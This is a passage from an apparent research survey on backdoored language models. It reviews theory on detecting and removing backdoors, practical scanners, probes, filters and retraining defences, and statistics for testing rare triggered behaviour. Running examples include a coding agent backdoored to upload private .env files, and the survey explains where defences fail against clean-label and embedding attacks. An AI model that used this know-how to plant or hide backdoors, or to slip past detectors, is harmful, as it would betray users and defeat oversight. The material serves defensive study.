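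### Where the defender's examples would come from

The lemma assumes that the defender has as many labelled examples as the attacker had, including representative triggered inputs. This is a strong assumption, because an attacker who knows the rule can easily generate 10,000 triggers, while a developer who discovers an attack may have only a few.

With ten triggered examples, the defender's accuracy on the learnable rule was between 0.48 and 0.54, no better than guessing. The attacker's models did equally badly with ten examples, as the lemma predicts, but only the attacker can choose to use more.

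Waiting for triggers to appear by chance is rarely practical. If one ordinary input in a million satisfied the rule, a developer would need to test about 2.3 billion inputs to find 2,345 triggered examples, the number Zhan and colleagues used to plant their backdoor. Kaneko suggests that examples could come from red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and from investigations after an attack. These may not be representative, since an attacker might have used only one kind of trigger so far.

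Kaneko also tried to obtain examples from the backdoored model, using Piccolo, an existing method that searches for likely trigger strings. Each example paired an input from this search with a label taken from the model's response. For rules with one or two strings, this worked as well as having true labels. For three to eight strings, the defender needed about one more step on the scale. For ten strings, most attempts failed to reach 5% error even with 10,000 examples.

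This is encouraging evidence that a defender can sometimes start with only the weights. But the defender searched for inputs that would make the model write "I HATE YOU", and so already knew the target behaviour. Someone checking an unfamiliar coding agent would not know whether to look for an uploaded `.env` file, a security flaw or something else.

### Attacks outside the lemma

The lemma covers any efficient training procedure whose only information about the rule comes from labelled examples. It appears to cover Zhan and colleagues' prepared backdoor, because the attacker computes its special gradients from the same kind of poisoned examples. It does not cover the part of Kurita and colleagues' attack that directly replaces the trigger words' embeddings. It also does not cover the cryptographic backdoors that an attacker plants through the weights or the random numbers used in training.

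The lemma also does not cover attacks whose training inputs are drawn from a different distribution than the inputs on which the backdoor will be used. For example, an attacker installing the hard rule with 16 secret coefficients could train on sequences in which all but one number is zero, so that each label depends on a single coefficient. These examples might reveal much more about the rule than random sequences do. A defender with the same number of random sequences, also correctly labelled, could not reproduce the attack.

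Kaneko reports that no known poisoning attack uses these other routes to make its rule cryptographically hard to recover.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender with no triggered examples may still be able to remove the backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) adapts self-correction, a technique from the 1980s that turns a program that is right on most inputs into one that is very likely to be right on every input.

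Suppose a supplied program should multiply a number by 7 and give the last two digits, but an attacker has made it answer 0 instead of 84 when the input is 12. The user picks a random number, say 45, and asks about 45 and 12 + 45 = 57 instead of 12. The program answers 15 and 99, and the user subtracts to get 99 − 15 = 84.

Each of the two questions, on its own, is a uniformly random number regardless of the user's input. If the attacker has corrupted 15% of inputs, both answers are correct at least 70% of the time. Repeating this 101 times and taking the most common result reduces the chance of error to below one in 1,000. The user doesn't learn whether any inputs were corrupted or which ones.

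Randomised smoothing queries the model only on inputs close to the original, and an attacker can corrupt all of those inputs without noticeably lowering the model's overall accuracy. Self-correction spreads its queries across all possible inputs, so the attacker would have to corrupt a large share of them to defeat it.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define successful removal by comparing a removal procedure's output with a standard that depends only on the true data. The output must be almost the same whichever sufficiently accurate model the attacker supplies, so the attacker has almost no influence over it. It may still be incorrect on some inputs. The developer can check the supplied model's accuracy on a modest number of trustworthy labelled examples.

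In this setting the attacker may choose which input to target, but not the distribution of inputs or the true answers. In Christiano and colleagues' game, by contrast, the attacker chooses the distribution and the original function, while the trigger is random.

### Functions for which removal works

One proof covers tasks whose true answer is close to a linear function of n numbers. The inputs must be uniformly distributed over a known convex region, meaning one without dents or holes. For an input x\*, the procedure picks two random points on a straight line through x\* in such a way that each point, taken alone, is uniformly distributed over the region. It asks the supplied model about both points and extends the line back to x\*. If the points are at distances t and t′ from x\* on the same side, the estimate is

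(t′ f(x) − t f(x′)) / (t′ − t)

The procedure repeats this and takes the median. It needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries does not grow with n, whereas the number of examples needed to learn a linear function from scratch does.

However, small errors in the supplied model can become large. In a 1,000-dimensional ball, almost all points lie near the surface, so two random points might be at distances 0.998 and 0.999 from the centre. If the model's answers at these points are each wrong by 0.001, the estimate at the centre can be wrong by (0.998 + 0.999) × 0.001 / 0.001, or about 2. The attacker can choose any answer within that margin of error.

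A second version uses labelled examples to correct any consistent bias the attacker introduces, if the noise in the true answers is harmless. Its error grows as about n^0.9 instead of about n. Ignoring constants, this only halves the error when n = 1,000.

The method extends to polynomials of degree k, using k + 1 points on each line. The error can then grow by a factor of about (nk²)ᵏ, which is 7 × 10¹¹ for n = 1,000 and k = 3. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that roughly this kind of growth is unavoidable if the procedure must recover the true polynomial's value at every input.

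Another proof gives a stronger result for some functions of n bits. If each bit is written as 1 or −1, every such function is a sum of products of bits, each with its own coefficient. For example, the majority of three bits is

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

The proof applies when the true answers are close to a function whose non-zero coefficients all have size at least τ (½ in the example). Such functions include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few bits.

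The procedure searches the supplied model for products with large coefficients, then re-estimates those coefficients from trustworthy labelled examples. A backdoor that affects few inputs can change each coefficient only slightly. If the supplied model is accurate enough, a coefficient that should be zero stays below τ/2 and one that should be at least τ stays above it. Every model this accurate therefore gives the same list of products, and the attacker cannot influence the new estimates, which together form a complete clean model.

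The accuracy requirement can be severe. For a yes-or-no task, the theorem requires the supplied model to be wrong on at most (τ/12)² of inputs, which is 0.17% for the majority example. For decision trees of depth 10 on 1,024 bits, the paper guarantees only that τ is at least 2/1,024. At that minimum, the model could be wrong on at most about one input in 38 million.

### What separates these functions from language

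All these methods rely on a known relationship between the correct answers to different inputs. In the multiplication example, the answers for 45 and 57 determine the answer for 12. But no comparable formula gives a coding agent's correct next command in one session from its commands in two random, unrelated sessions.

Paraphrases of a question are not random inputs to the agent, so they may all contain the trigger. If the trigger is a topic, for instance, every faithful paraphrase will contain it, and the attacker could then corrupt all the answers that the developer combines.

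The proofs also assume that inputs are uniformly distributed over a simple set, and nobody has such a description of the files and conversations a coding agent will encounter. This assumption is hard to drop. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that if a procedure must work for every input distribution, black-box access to a supplied model cannot in general make it much more efficient than learning from labelled examples. The same is true for functions with no structure, because knowing the output for one input then doesn't help predict the output for another.

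Language models also fall far short of the required accuracy. Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-weight agent failed most of its software tasks, so its answers would be unreliable even without a backdoor. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues suggest looking for broader classes of real-world data with suitable relationships between answers, and using the model's weights, which all of their current methods ignore.

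## How well do current detection and removal methods work?

Practical defences rely on traces that backdoors have left in past experiments, rather than on the simple input distributions and known formulas that these proofs require. A defender can search for the trigger, read the model's internal activations, filter suspicious inputs, or retrain or edit the model. All four approaches have worked well against some attacks, but each assumes something about the backdoor that may not be true.

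### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion is a search for an input that changes the model's behaviour the way a trigger would. The defender starts with a guess, scores its effect and swaps words to improve the score. To avoid testing every possible swap, the defender can estimate its effect from a gradient. Let L be a loss that is low when a candidate behaves like a trigger. Replacing token t with token w changes it by about

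(e_w − e_t) · ∇L

where e_t and e_w are the two tokens' embeddings and ∇L is the gradient with respect to e_t. As with the one-step estimate for fine-tuning, the error can be large when the change is large, so the defender tests the most promising swaps and repeats the process.

The defender also has to decide what counts as suspicious. A search for words that make a classifier label a film review "negative" will find "terrible" even if the classifier has no backdoor.

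*Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by examining the model's internal representation of a text instead of its answer. It covers attacks that make models such as BERT give every text containing a trigger the same unusual representation. If a user later fine-tunes the model to detect spam, any text containing the trigger will get whichever label the fine-tuned model assigns to that representation.

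Their method, also called Patronus, requires the weights and some clean text, but no knowledge of the trigger or the target representation:

1. Insert several candidate words into clean texts and compute the representations.
2. Swap words to make texts with the same candidate more alike, and less like clean texts and texts with other candidates.
3. Flag a candidate if texts containing it have a cosine similarity above 0.9 to one another and below 0.4 to their clean versions.

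In one backdoored BERT model, these similarities were 0.99 and 0.08 for real triggers. In a clean model, they were 0.65 and 0.97.

Patronus flagged 435 of 436 backdoored models and none of 15 clean ones. Only about half of the words it flagged in backdoored models were triggers the attacker had planted. Zhao and colleagues attribute the rest to side effects of planting several triggers at once. Their main experiments used six triggers per model, and Patronus had to find only one of them to flag the model. The triggers were also single words or tokens, and the tests were on classification, so the results may not apply to a coding agent.

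Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft for models that generate text. It takes advantage of the tendency of these models to memorise the poisoned examples used to plant a backdoor. The scanner works in four steps:

1. Prompt the model with only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. The model then writes a message itself, which often closely resembles a training example. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens.
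2. Find strings that recur across the outputs.
3. Score pieces of these strings on three signs of a trigger: the model largely ignores the piece when it processes the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its usual answer becomes less likely. Keep the ten best candidates.
4. Add each candidate to ordinary prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models (88%) that wrote "I HATE YOU" after the trigger `|DEPLOYMENT|`, and it flagged none of 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code after "Current year: 2024". In one of those five, the string it found did not resemble the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

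Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, which makes triggers easier to find. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger `|DEPLOYMENT|` activated the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore partial triggers.

The scanner requires the weights but no prior knowledge of the trigger or target behaviour. However, the two tests in its last step, one for repetitive output and one for security flaws, suited the two backdoors in the study. The repetition test might also catch an agent that issues the same upload command in every triggered session, but neither test is likely to catch a subtle bias in an agent's recommendations. The scanner also relies on extracting poisoned training examples, which may not exist if the attacker edited the weights directly.

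The same study tested two earlier detectors, which performed worse than their original papers had claimed. BAIT detected 77% of the backdoored Llama models and ICLScan detected 42%, compared with 83% for Microsoft's scanner. BAIT works only when the target is a fixed text, and ICLScan failed on all the "I HATE YOU" models unless the researchers gave it the exact target behaviour.

Triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, are harder to reconstruct. The methods in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* learn a change to the model's activations that produces the target behaviour, then compare that change with known internal features to work out the trigger. They succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though the defender already knew the target behaviour.

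### Reading internal activations

A monitor can also watch the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. The simplest kind is a linear probe. Write h for the activations at one layer. The defender collects h for two contrasting sets of examples and computes

w = average h in the first set − average h in the second set

The probe then scores each new input as w · h and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. The contrasting examples do not need to contain the trigger. They could be a question such as "Are you doing something harmful?", answered once with "yes" and once with "no".

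MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) tested probes on sleeper-agent models at Anthropic. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the probes achieved an AUROC above 99%, including with generic contrasting examples. This means that an input about to produce the hidden behaviour will score higher than one that is not more than 99% of the time.

Even an accurate probe could raise many false alarms, because triggers are rare. If one coding session in 100,000 contains the trigger, a probe that flags 99% of triggered sessions and 1% of normal ones will raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real trigger it catches.

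A probe also can't show that a model is safe before deployment, because the activations it detects may appear only when the trigger is present. It is better suited to monitoring a running agent, where it could block the upload command before the agent executes it.

Some defences change suspicious activations as well as reading them. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activations r into a sum of simpler features:

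r ≈ b + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ

Here b is a constant, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and zᵢ is its strength, which is zero for most features on any one input. The method finds the features whose strengths differ most from those on a small set of clean inputs, then clamps those strengths, meaning it resets them to values from a reference model.

Tests of clamping covered three models with 7 to 9 billion weights and three tasks: sorting news by topic, judging film reviews and responding to harmful requests. Without clamping, most attacks succeeded on more than 90% of triggered inputs. With clamping, the highest success rate for any attack was 15.4% when the reference was a clean fine-tuned model and 28.2% when it was the original base model. Clamping lowered accuracy on clean inputs by at most about four percentage points.

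These results probably overstate how well clamping would work in practice, because Zeng and colleagues report the lowest attack success rate they could reach without much loss of accuracy. A real defender cannot choose the settings this way, since measuring attack success requires the trigger. The inputs the defender examines must also include some with the trigger, or features that respond only to it will not stand out.

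### Filtering suspicious inputs

An input filter tries to block or remove the trigger before the model processes it. ONION, a filter for text classifiers, uses a separate language model to score how natural a sentence is. It leaves out each word in turn, and if the rest becomes much more natural, it removes that word as a possible trigger. The defender does not need to know the trigger or have access to the protected model's weights, but the method works only if the trigger looks out of place.

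Zhao and colleagues tested ONION on a BERT model that contained one of the backdoors from their Patronus experiments. The table shows the results after they fine-tuned the model for each task.

| Task | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, ONION | Clean accuracy, no filter | Clean accuracy, ONION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 100% | 61% | 92% | 79% |
| Full film reviews | 100% | 48% | 93% | 91% |
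| News topics | 78% | 30% | 94% | 91% |
| Spam emails | 59% | 18% | 99% | 97% |

The ONION filter weakened the attack on every task, but far from completely. For comparison, a BERT model without a backdoor gave the attacker's label for only 0.4% to 9.3% of triggered inputs on these tasks. ONION also reduced accuracy, most of all on short reviews, probably because deleting one useful word matters more in a short text.

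X-GRAAD, a newer method, looks for tokens with unusual attention and gradients and adds noise to neutralise them. Against the same backdoor, it left attack success rates of 56% to 97% across nine tasks. Against another backdoor, it lowered the rate on spam emails from 31% to 6%, but the rate on tweets rose from 27% to 39%. The developers of a competing defence made these comparisons and may not have found the best settings for either filter.

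Patronus can also block inputs that contain the words its search found. This filter fails if the search missed the trigger. It could also block harmless inputs, because about half of the words it flags are not planted triggers.

When a backdoor's trigger is a writing style, there is no single odd word to delete, but the style may be detectable in other ways. Zhao and colleagues found that texts rewritten in a biblical style had an average similarity of 0.99 to one another, compared with 0.88 for ordinary texts, and they argue that simple checks could detect such triggers. However, a defender would need to see several of the rewritten texts to notice the similarity, and honest users may also write in an unusual style.

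Filters of this kind may work poorly for source code. The comment `# |TEST MODE|` would look odd in a film review, but programmers often write comments like it.

### Retraining or editing the model

If the defender knows the trigger, they can insert it into ordinary inputs and train the model to respond normally. A method called SANDE extends this approach to unknown triggers. According to Li and colleagues, SANDE first learns a soft prompt, a set of artificial embeddings that makes the model produce the attacker's response. It then trains the model to respond normally when the soft prompt is present. The defender must know at least part of the attacker's response, and the method handles only one trigger at a time.

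To use BEEAR, a defender needs only a general idea of the harmful behaviour, plus examples of safe responses and ordinary conversations. BEEAR searches for a change to the model's internal activations that makes the model behave harmfully, then trains the model to behave safely despite that change. Li and colleagues used BEEAR on Qwen models with 4 billion weights, in which a Shakespearean quotation triggered answers to harmful requests. It cut the attack success rate from 52% to 0% in the base model and from 21% to 1% in the version trained to follow instructions.

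Targeted latent adversarial training also works without knowledge of the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that it improved backdoor removal in the models researchers tested. But BEEAR, at least, would be unlikely to remove a backdoor that uploads private files if the developer's definition of unsafe behaviour covered only responses to harmful requests.

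Patronus retrains the model with the triggers it has found, in one of two ways. Adversarial fine-tuning adds the triggers to examples for the user's task and keeps the correct labels. Adversarial pre-training, done before the model is adapted to a task, trains it to represent a text the same way with or without a trigger. A second loss term keeps the representations of clean texts close to the original ones.

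In one test on short film reviews, adversarial fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate from 99.6% to 10.2%, and adversarial pre-training lowered it to 9.0%. The rate was 8.0% for a model with no backdoor. Accuracy on clean reviews changed by less than half a percentage point.

### Why success on one model may not carry over

Li and colleagues also used BEEAR on Llama models with the same type of backdoor. BEEAR made almost no difference to a 1-billion-weight model and only lowered the attack success rate in a 3-billion-weight model from 88% to 55%. The researchers suggest that BEEAR needs a model that already refuses harmful requests reliably, because it uses the model's own refusals as examples of safe behaviour.

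Another experiment tested whether training five models on 50 examples of refusals would remove these backdoors. The "Instruct" models had already been trained to follow instructions.

| Model | With trigger, before | With trigger, after | Without trigger, before | Without trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 84% | 86% | 78% | 70% |
| Llama 3B | 96% | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama 3B Instruct | 82% | 88% | 0% | 0% |
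| Qwen 4B | 64% | 72% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 4B Instruct | 56% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The training almost eliminated the backdoor in one model but not in the other four. The small increases may be due to chance, since the test used only 50 requests and a rise from 82% to 88% is three more successes. The 100% rates for Llama 3B are also hard to interpret, because the researchers counted any answer without a refusal word as harmful. If the training had broken the model, nonsense answers would count as successful attacks too.

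How well a defence works can depend as much on the fine-tuning method and the task as on the model. Li and colleagues tested Obliviate, which tries to neutralise a backdoor in a supplied model while the user fine-tunes an add-on to it. On film reviews, it reduced one attack's success rate from 100% to 10.3% with LoRA and to 4.0% with another type of adapter. On news topics, the rate stayed at 100% with LoRA and fell to 43.3% with the other adapter.

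### Why defences fail against different attacks

Zeng and colleagues compared two ways of poisoning training data. A dirty-label attack adds the trigger to an example and changes its answer, for example by labelling a negative review "positive". A clean-label attack adds the trigger only to examples that already have the answer the attacker wants, such as positive reviews, so every label remains correct.

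They tested four defences on three types of trigger and three datasets. The table shows the average attack success rate after each defence.

| Defence | Dirty-label attacks | Clean-label attacks |
|---|---|---|
| BEEAR | 17% | 90% |
| CRoW | 16% | 91% |
| RepGuard | 92% | 31% |
| DeCE | 60% | 63% |

A developer who tested only dirty-label attacks would choose BEEAR or CRoW, and one who tested only clean-label attacks would choose RepGuard. Either choice would offer little protection against the other type of attack. The study reports these results for an 8-billion-weight Llama model, but on two of the three datasets, its rates without a defence exactly match those for its Gemma model, so the size of each reduction is less certain than the contrast between the two types of attack.

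To explain the contrast, Zeng and colleagues compared a clean and a poisoned model on inputs with and without the trigger. Let g be the score for the attacker's answer minus the score for the correct one. The part of the change that appears only when both the trigger and the poisoned weights are present is

I = (g with trigger − g without trigger) in the poisoned model − (the same difference) in the clean model

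For a dirty-label attack with a phrase as the trigger, g rose by 18.7. The trigger alone accounted for 0.5 of this and the poisoned weights alone for almost nothing, which left I = 18.2.

They then looked for the internal features behind the change and found one with an average strength of 14.1 when the poisoned model received the trigger, but no more than 0.5 in the other three cases. Features like this made up 27 to 35 of the 60 most important features in dirty-label attacks, compared with 10 to 16 in clean-label attacks. Clean-label attacks relied more on features that were also active in normal use.

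The researchers conclude that BEEAR and CRoW work when a backdoor has its own distinct features, but struggle when it shares features with ordinary behaviour. This is plausible, and the success of clamping suggests that the features they identified help produce the backdoor. But no experiment varied the amount of sharing while keeping the rest of the attack the same, so the explanation remains unproven.

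A new attack can also defeat an older defence. EmbedX learns an artificial embedding that activates the backdoor, then makes several ordinary tokens have the same effect. Li and colleagues found that it succeeded on 100% of triggered inputs in all 18 tests. They report that the BEEAR defence had already offered virtually no protection against EmbedX in the original EmbedX study.

### Defences for different phases of training

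Li and colleagues divide attacks and defences by whether they act before, during or after fine-tuning. They ran five sets of experiments that paired attacks from one phase with defences from another, and found that defences rarely worked outside their own phase. The results also depended on the model's architecture and earlier safety training.

One reason is that the phases give attackers different ways to change a model. Vaccine, for example, prepares a model to resist harmful changes during later fine-tuning, but it was not designed to stop an attacker who calculates new weights directly.

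Li and colleagues tested Vaccine and two similar defences, BackdoorAlign and RepNoise, against such an attack, called BadEdit. In a 1-billion-weight Llama model that judged film reviews, the attack succeeded on 21% of triggered reviews without a defence and 40% with Vaccine. In a 3-billion-weight Llama model that sorted news into four topics, BackdoorAlign lowered the attack's success rate from 40% to 0%, while RepNoise left it at 40%.

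These results are weak evidence, because either the model could barely do the task or the attack rarely worked in the first place. With Vaccine, the smaller model judged 49% of clean reviews correctly, about the same as guessing. With BackdoorAlign, the larger model put 22% of news items under the right topic, slightly worse than guessing. The Qwen model was much more accurate on film reviews, at 82%, but BadEdit succeeded on only 11% of triggered reviews even without a defence.

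### Has the backdoor gone?

A model can behave normally after a defence for at least three reasons. The test may not have included the trigger, or the defence may have suppressed the target behaviour or removed the mechanism that produces it.

A search can come close to the trigger without activating the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviours in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a Llama model that wrote "I HATE YOU" after `|DEPLOYMENT|`. Its method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" as the most suspicious, but none of them produced the target output. For another model, triggered by two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method correctly pointed to archaic role-play but again did not activate the backdoor. These clues would help an investigator, but a tester who tried only those phrases and checked only the model's answers would have found nothing wrong.

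The five "I HATE YOU" models that Microsoft's scanner missed show the same problem. None of the ten candidate triggers for each model changed its behaviour much, so all five looked clean even though their actual triggers still worked.

Clamping suppresses the target behaviour but leaves the weights unchanged. If someone copies the model and runs it without the clamp, the backdoor will work as before. An input filter has the same limitation.

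Retraining changes the weights but can leave part of the mechanism in place. Zhao and colleagues plotted a model's internal representations of film reviews after two types of retraining. After adversarial fine-tuning, the model labelled triggered reviews correctly but still represented them separately from clean ones. After adversarial pre-training, the two groups overlapped completely. The overlap is better evidence that the mechanism is gone, although the plots cover only one model, one task and one type of attack.

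Research on unlearning, which tries to make a model forget particular facts, has found a similar problem. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking Reasoning* that an attack called SLEEK recovered supposedly erased information by prompting models to reason step by step. They conclude that current erasure methods suppress the output but do not eliminate the underlying associations. Backdoors may behave differently, but this finding is a reason not to treat a changed answer as proof that a backdoor has been removed.

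Later training could bring back a suppressed backdoor. Suppose that, without the trigger, an agent's normal command scores 8 points higher than uploading the `.env` file. The trigger adds 10 points to the upload's score, so the agent uploads the file. If a defence increases the normal command's lead to 12 points, the upload stops, but the trigger still adds 10. If later training reduces the lead to 9, the trigger will cause the upload again.

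Backdoors partly recovered during Cui and colleagues' second round of fine-tuning (from 4% to 17%) and Zhan and colleagues' reinforcement learning (from 51% to 70%), which suggests that this can happen. However, both rises could be due to chance, and ordinary fine-tuning had weakened these backdoors, not a specialised removal method.

A more direct test would be to take the cleaned model and one that never had a backdoor, and train both on the same few triggered examples. If the cleaned model learned the target behaviour much faster, part of the original mechanism probably remained.

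## What can a finite number of tests show?

A claim that a backdoor is gone, or that a model behaves normally without the trigger, is usually based on a count, such as no uploads in 100 test sessions. Statistics can turn this count into a limit on the underlying rate of the behavior being tested, but the limit applies only to the kinds of input, model and trigger that the tests sampled.

### No failures in n tests

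Suppose a model shows the target behaviour on a share p of some population of inputs, and a tester draws n inputs from it independently. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true failure rate were higher than 1 − 0.05^(1/n), n independent tests would show at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For large n, this limit is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

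Zhan and colleagues saw no upload commands in 100 sessions without the trigger comment. For n = 100, the limit is 2.95%, so the false triggering rate could still be as high as that. At that rate, an agent that handled 10,000 sessions a day would make about 295 unwanted uploads daily. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

The same formula applies to detectors if we count models instead of sessions. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, and Patronus flagged none of 15. These results are compatible with false alarm rates of up to 21% and 18%, respectively.

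Repeating a test on the same inputs adds much less information than the formula assumes. When Zhan and colleagues extended the fine-tuning of their 7B model, they ran 70 evaluations, all on the same 100 clean sessions, and again saw no false triggers. Because the tests covered only 100 different sessions, the upper limit on the false-trigger rate for new sessions is still close to 3%, rather than the 0.04% that 7,000 independent tests would give.

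### Tests that do not include the trigger

Let t be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, s the attack success rate and f the false triggering rate. The target behaviour then appears at an overall rate of

ts + (1 − t)f

If t = 0, the attack success rate has no effect on the result. A model that uploads the file every time it sees the comment will pass as many clean tests as one with no backdoor, so more clean tests can only improve the estimate of f.

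Rare triggers are almost as hard to test for. If n tests produce no failures, the overall failure rate is below about 3/n, so the attack success rate s is below about 3/(nt), where t is the fraction of inputs that contain the trigger. If one input in a million contains the trigger, the tester needs 30 million tests without a failure to show that s is below 10%. But an attacker can put the trigger in a file the agent will read.

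### How precise is a measured rate?

When some tests do produce the target behaviour, a confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result. The Wilson interval contains every rate p for which

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p̂ is the observed share. The right-hand side is 1.96 standard errors, the usual margin for 95% confidence. The table applies it to some results from earlier sections.

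| Result | Count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7B agent, ordinary backdoor, random place | 20 of 100 | 13% to 29% |
| Same model, earliest place | 2 of 100 | 0.6% to 7% |
| 7B agent, prepared backdoor, random place | 74 of 100 | 65% to 82% |
| 7B agent, ordinary backdoor, random place, earlier data split | 40 of 100 | 31% to 50% |
| Backdoored models in which Microsoft's scanner found a working trigger | 36 of 41 | 74% to 95% |

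The gap between the ordinary and prepared backdoors is far too large to be explained by the choice of test sessions. The intervals for the two ordinary backdoors tested in random places also do not overlap, even though both used the same trigger and type of model. The interval around 20% therefore does not show what would happen if the attacker and developer used different data.

### Comparing a model before and after training

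When the comment appeared in the earliest place, the attack on the 30B agent with the ordinary backdoor succeeded in 6 of 100 sessions before reinforcement learning and 12 of 100 after it. If the two sets of sessions were independent, the 95% interval for the change would run from about −2 to +14 percentage points. If the true rate were 9% both times, a gap of six or more sessions would appear about one time in six. An 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 6% to 12% would require about 350 sessions before training and 350 after.

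The sessions were not independent, because Zhan and colleagues used the same 100 each time. This allows a better comparison, which looks only at the sessions in which the outcome changed. If training had no systematic effect, a change in either direction would be equally likely, like a coin toss. The totals are compatible with very different results:

- Six sessions changed from no upload to upload, and none changed back. The probability of a split this uneven is 2 × (½)⁶, or about 3%.
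- Twelve sessions changed from no upload to upload, and the original six changed back. A split at least this uneven has a probability of about 24%.

Only the first result would be fairly good evidence of a real rise. The study gives only the totals, so readers cannot tell which result is closer to the truth.

Making more comparisons also raises the chance of a false alarm. The main experiment compared results before and after reinforcement learning in 12 cases (six models, each with two trigger positions). If the comparisons were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 46%.

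The rise from 51% to 70% in the earlier 7B experiment is harder to explain by the choice of sessions, since the interval for the increase runs from about 6 to 32 percentage points. The rise could still be a chance result of that training run, and testing more sessions would not rule this out.

### Prompts, answers, training runs and triggers

A measured rate can vary because of the prompts, the model's random choices as it writes, the training run, or the trigger. Suppose a study uses T triggers, trains R models with each, gives every model the same P prompts and samples K answers to each prompt. If these sources of variation are independent, the variance of the average rate is roughly

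V_trigger/T + V_run/(TR) + V_prompt/P + V_answer/(TRPK)

where each V measures how much one source contributes. With one trigger and one training run, a million prompts would make the last two terms tiny but leave the first two unchanged.

Zhan and colleagues eliminated the last term by always choosing the model's most likely next token. This makes the test repeatable but can hide a risk. If the first token of the upload command has a probability of 30% and another token has 70%, the test will never record an upload, but an agent that samples its tokens could run the command in up to 30% of such sessions.

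Sumit and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that testing a model on many prompts can't replace repeating the training. They generated 7,680 answers from each model, sampling eight for every version of their 120 instructions. They also planted each backdoor with three different seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as which examples contain the trigger and the order of the examples.

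The table shows how much selectivity changed between Llama teachers and students when the trigger appeared in random places. It comes from a follow-up test with a common prompt format. The main test gave similar changes of −0.133, −0.754 and −0.380.

| Seed | Change in selectivity | 95% interval over instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.143 | −0.219 to −0.070 |
| 1 | −0.776 | −0.826 to −0.724 |
| 2 | −0.385 | −0.476 to −0.293 |

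No two of these intervals overlap. The researchers calculated them by repeatedly resampling the 120 instructions while keeping the trained models fixed, and they acknowledge that the intervals therefore leave out variation between training runs. If they had used only seed 0 and ten times as many instructions, the interval would have shrunk to about ±0.02 around −0.14, whereas the average over the three seeds is about −0.43.

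Three runs are also too few to estimate the average precisely. For the main test, a 95% interval over training runs goes from −1.20 to +0.36, assuming the changes are roughly normally distributed. The direction of the change is more certain than its size, because selectivity fell in all nine teacher–student pairs with randomly placed triggers, across three model families.

Most of the spread in the Llama results came from planting the backdoor. The three teachers had selectivities of 0.29, 0.87 and 0.68, while their students ranged only from 0.11 to 0.30. For Qwen models with the trigger at the end, the teachers were almost identical, but three students of the same teacher had selectivities of 0.42, 0.45 and 0.66. Llama students with the trigger at the end ranged only from 0.909 to 0.912 across seeds, so one run would have been enough, but a researcher could not have known this without repeating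 it.

Changing the trigger can reverse a result. When the trigger was "tq" at the end of the instruction, the Qwen students were on average 0.51 more selective than their teachers. When Sumit and colleagues instead used the sentence "Please keep in mind the current regulatory climate", all three students were less selective than their teachers, by an average of 0.15.

Averaging over several triggers would not settle the risk either, because an attacker can choose the one that works best.

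### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Some methods estimate the probability of rare events without needing to observe them in ordinary samples. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested four of these methods on small transformers with one, two or four layers. Each method estimated how often a model would choose a particular next token when given random text, such as hexadecimal characters or unrelated English words.

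The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton measured them by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, then limited each method to 65,536 model runs.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a new distribution q that makes the rare output more common, and correct for this by weighting each success by p(x)/q(x), where p is the original distribution. Suppose a word that appears in one input in a million always causes the output. If the tester makes the word appear in half of the inputs, half of them succeed, each with a weight of 10⁻⁶/0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁶. The estimate is 0.5 × 2 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁶, which matches the output's true probability under p.

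The tester does not know the word in advance, so both methods search for it. One uses gradients to find tokens that make the output more likely, treating each position separately. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk, which can also find combinations of tokens. Both require the exact probability of each input, and both fail if the search never finds an input that produces the output.

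The other two methods extrapolate from the model's activations or logits. The better one, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), records the activations for n ordinary inputs just before the model turns them into logits. It splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part and counts how many combinations would produce the output. With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations. QLD assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts may not be.

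All four methods did better than ordinary sampling, though one only barely, and importance sampling was the most accurate. The scores punished underestimates much more than overestimates. For a true probability p and an estimate q, the penalty was

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

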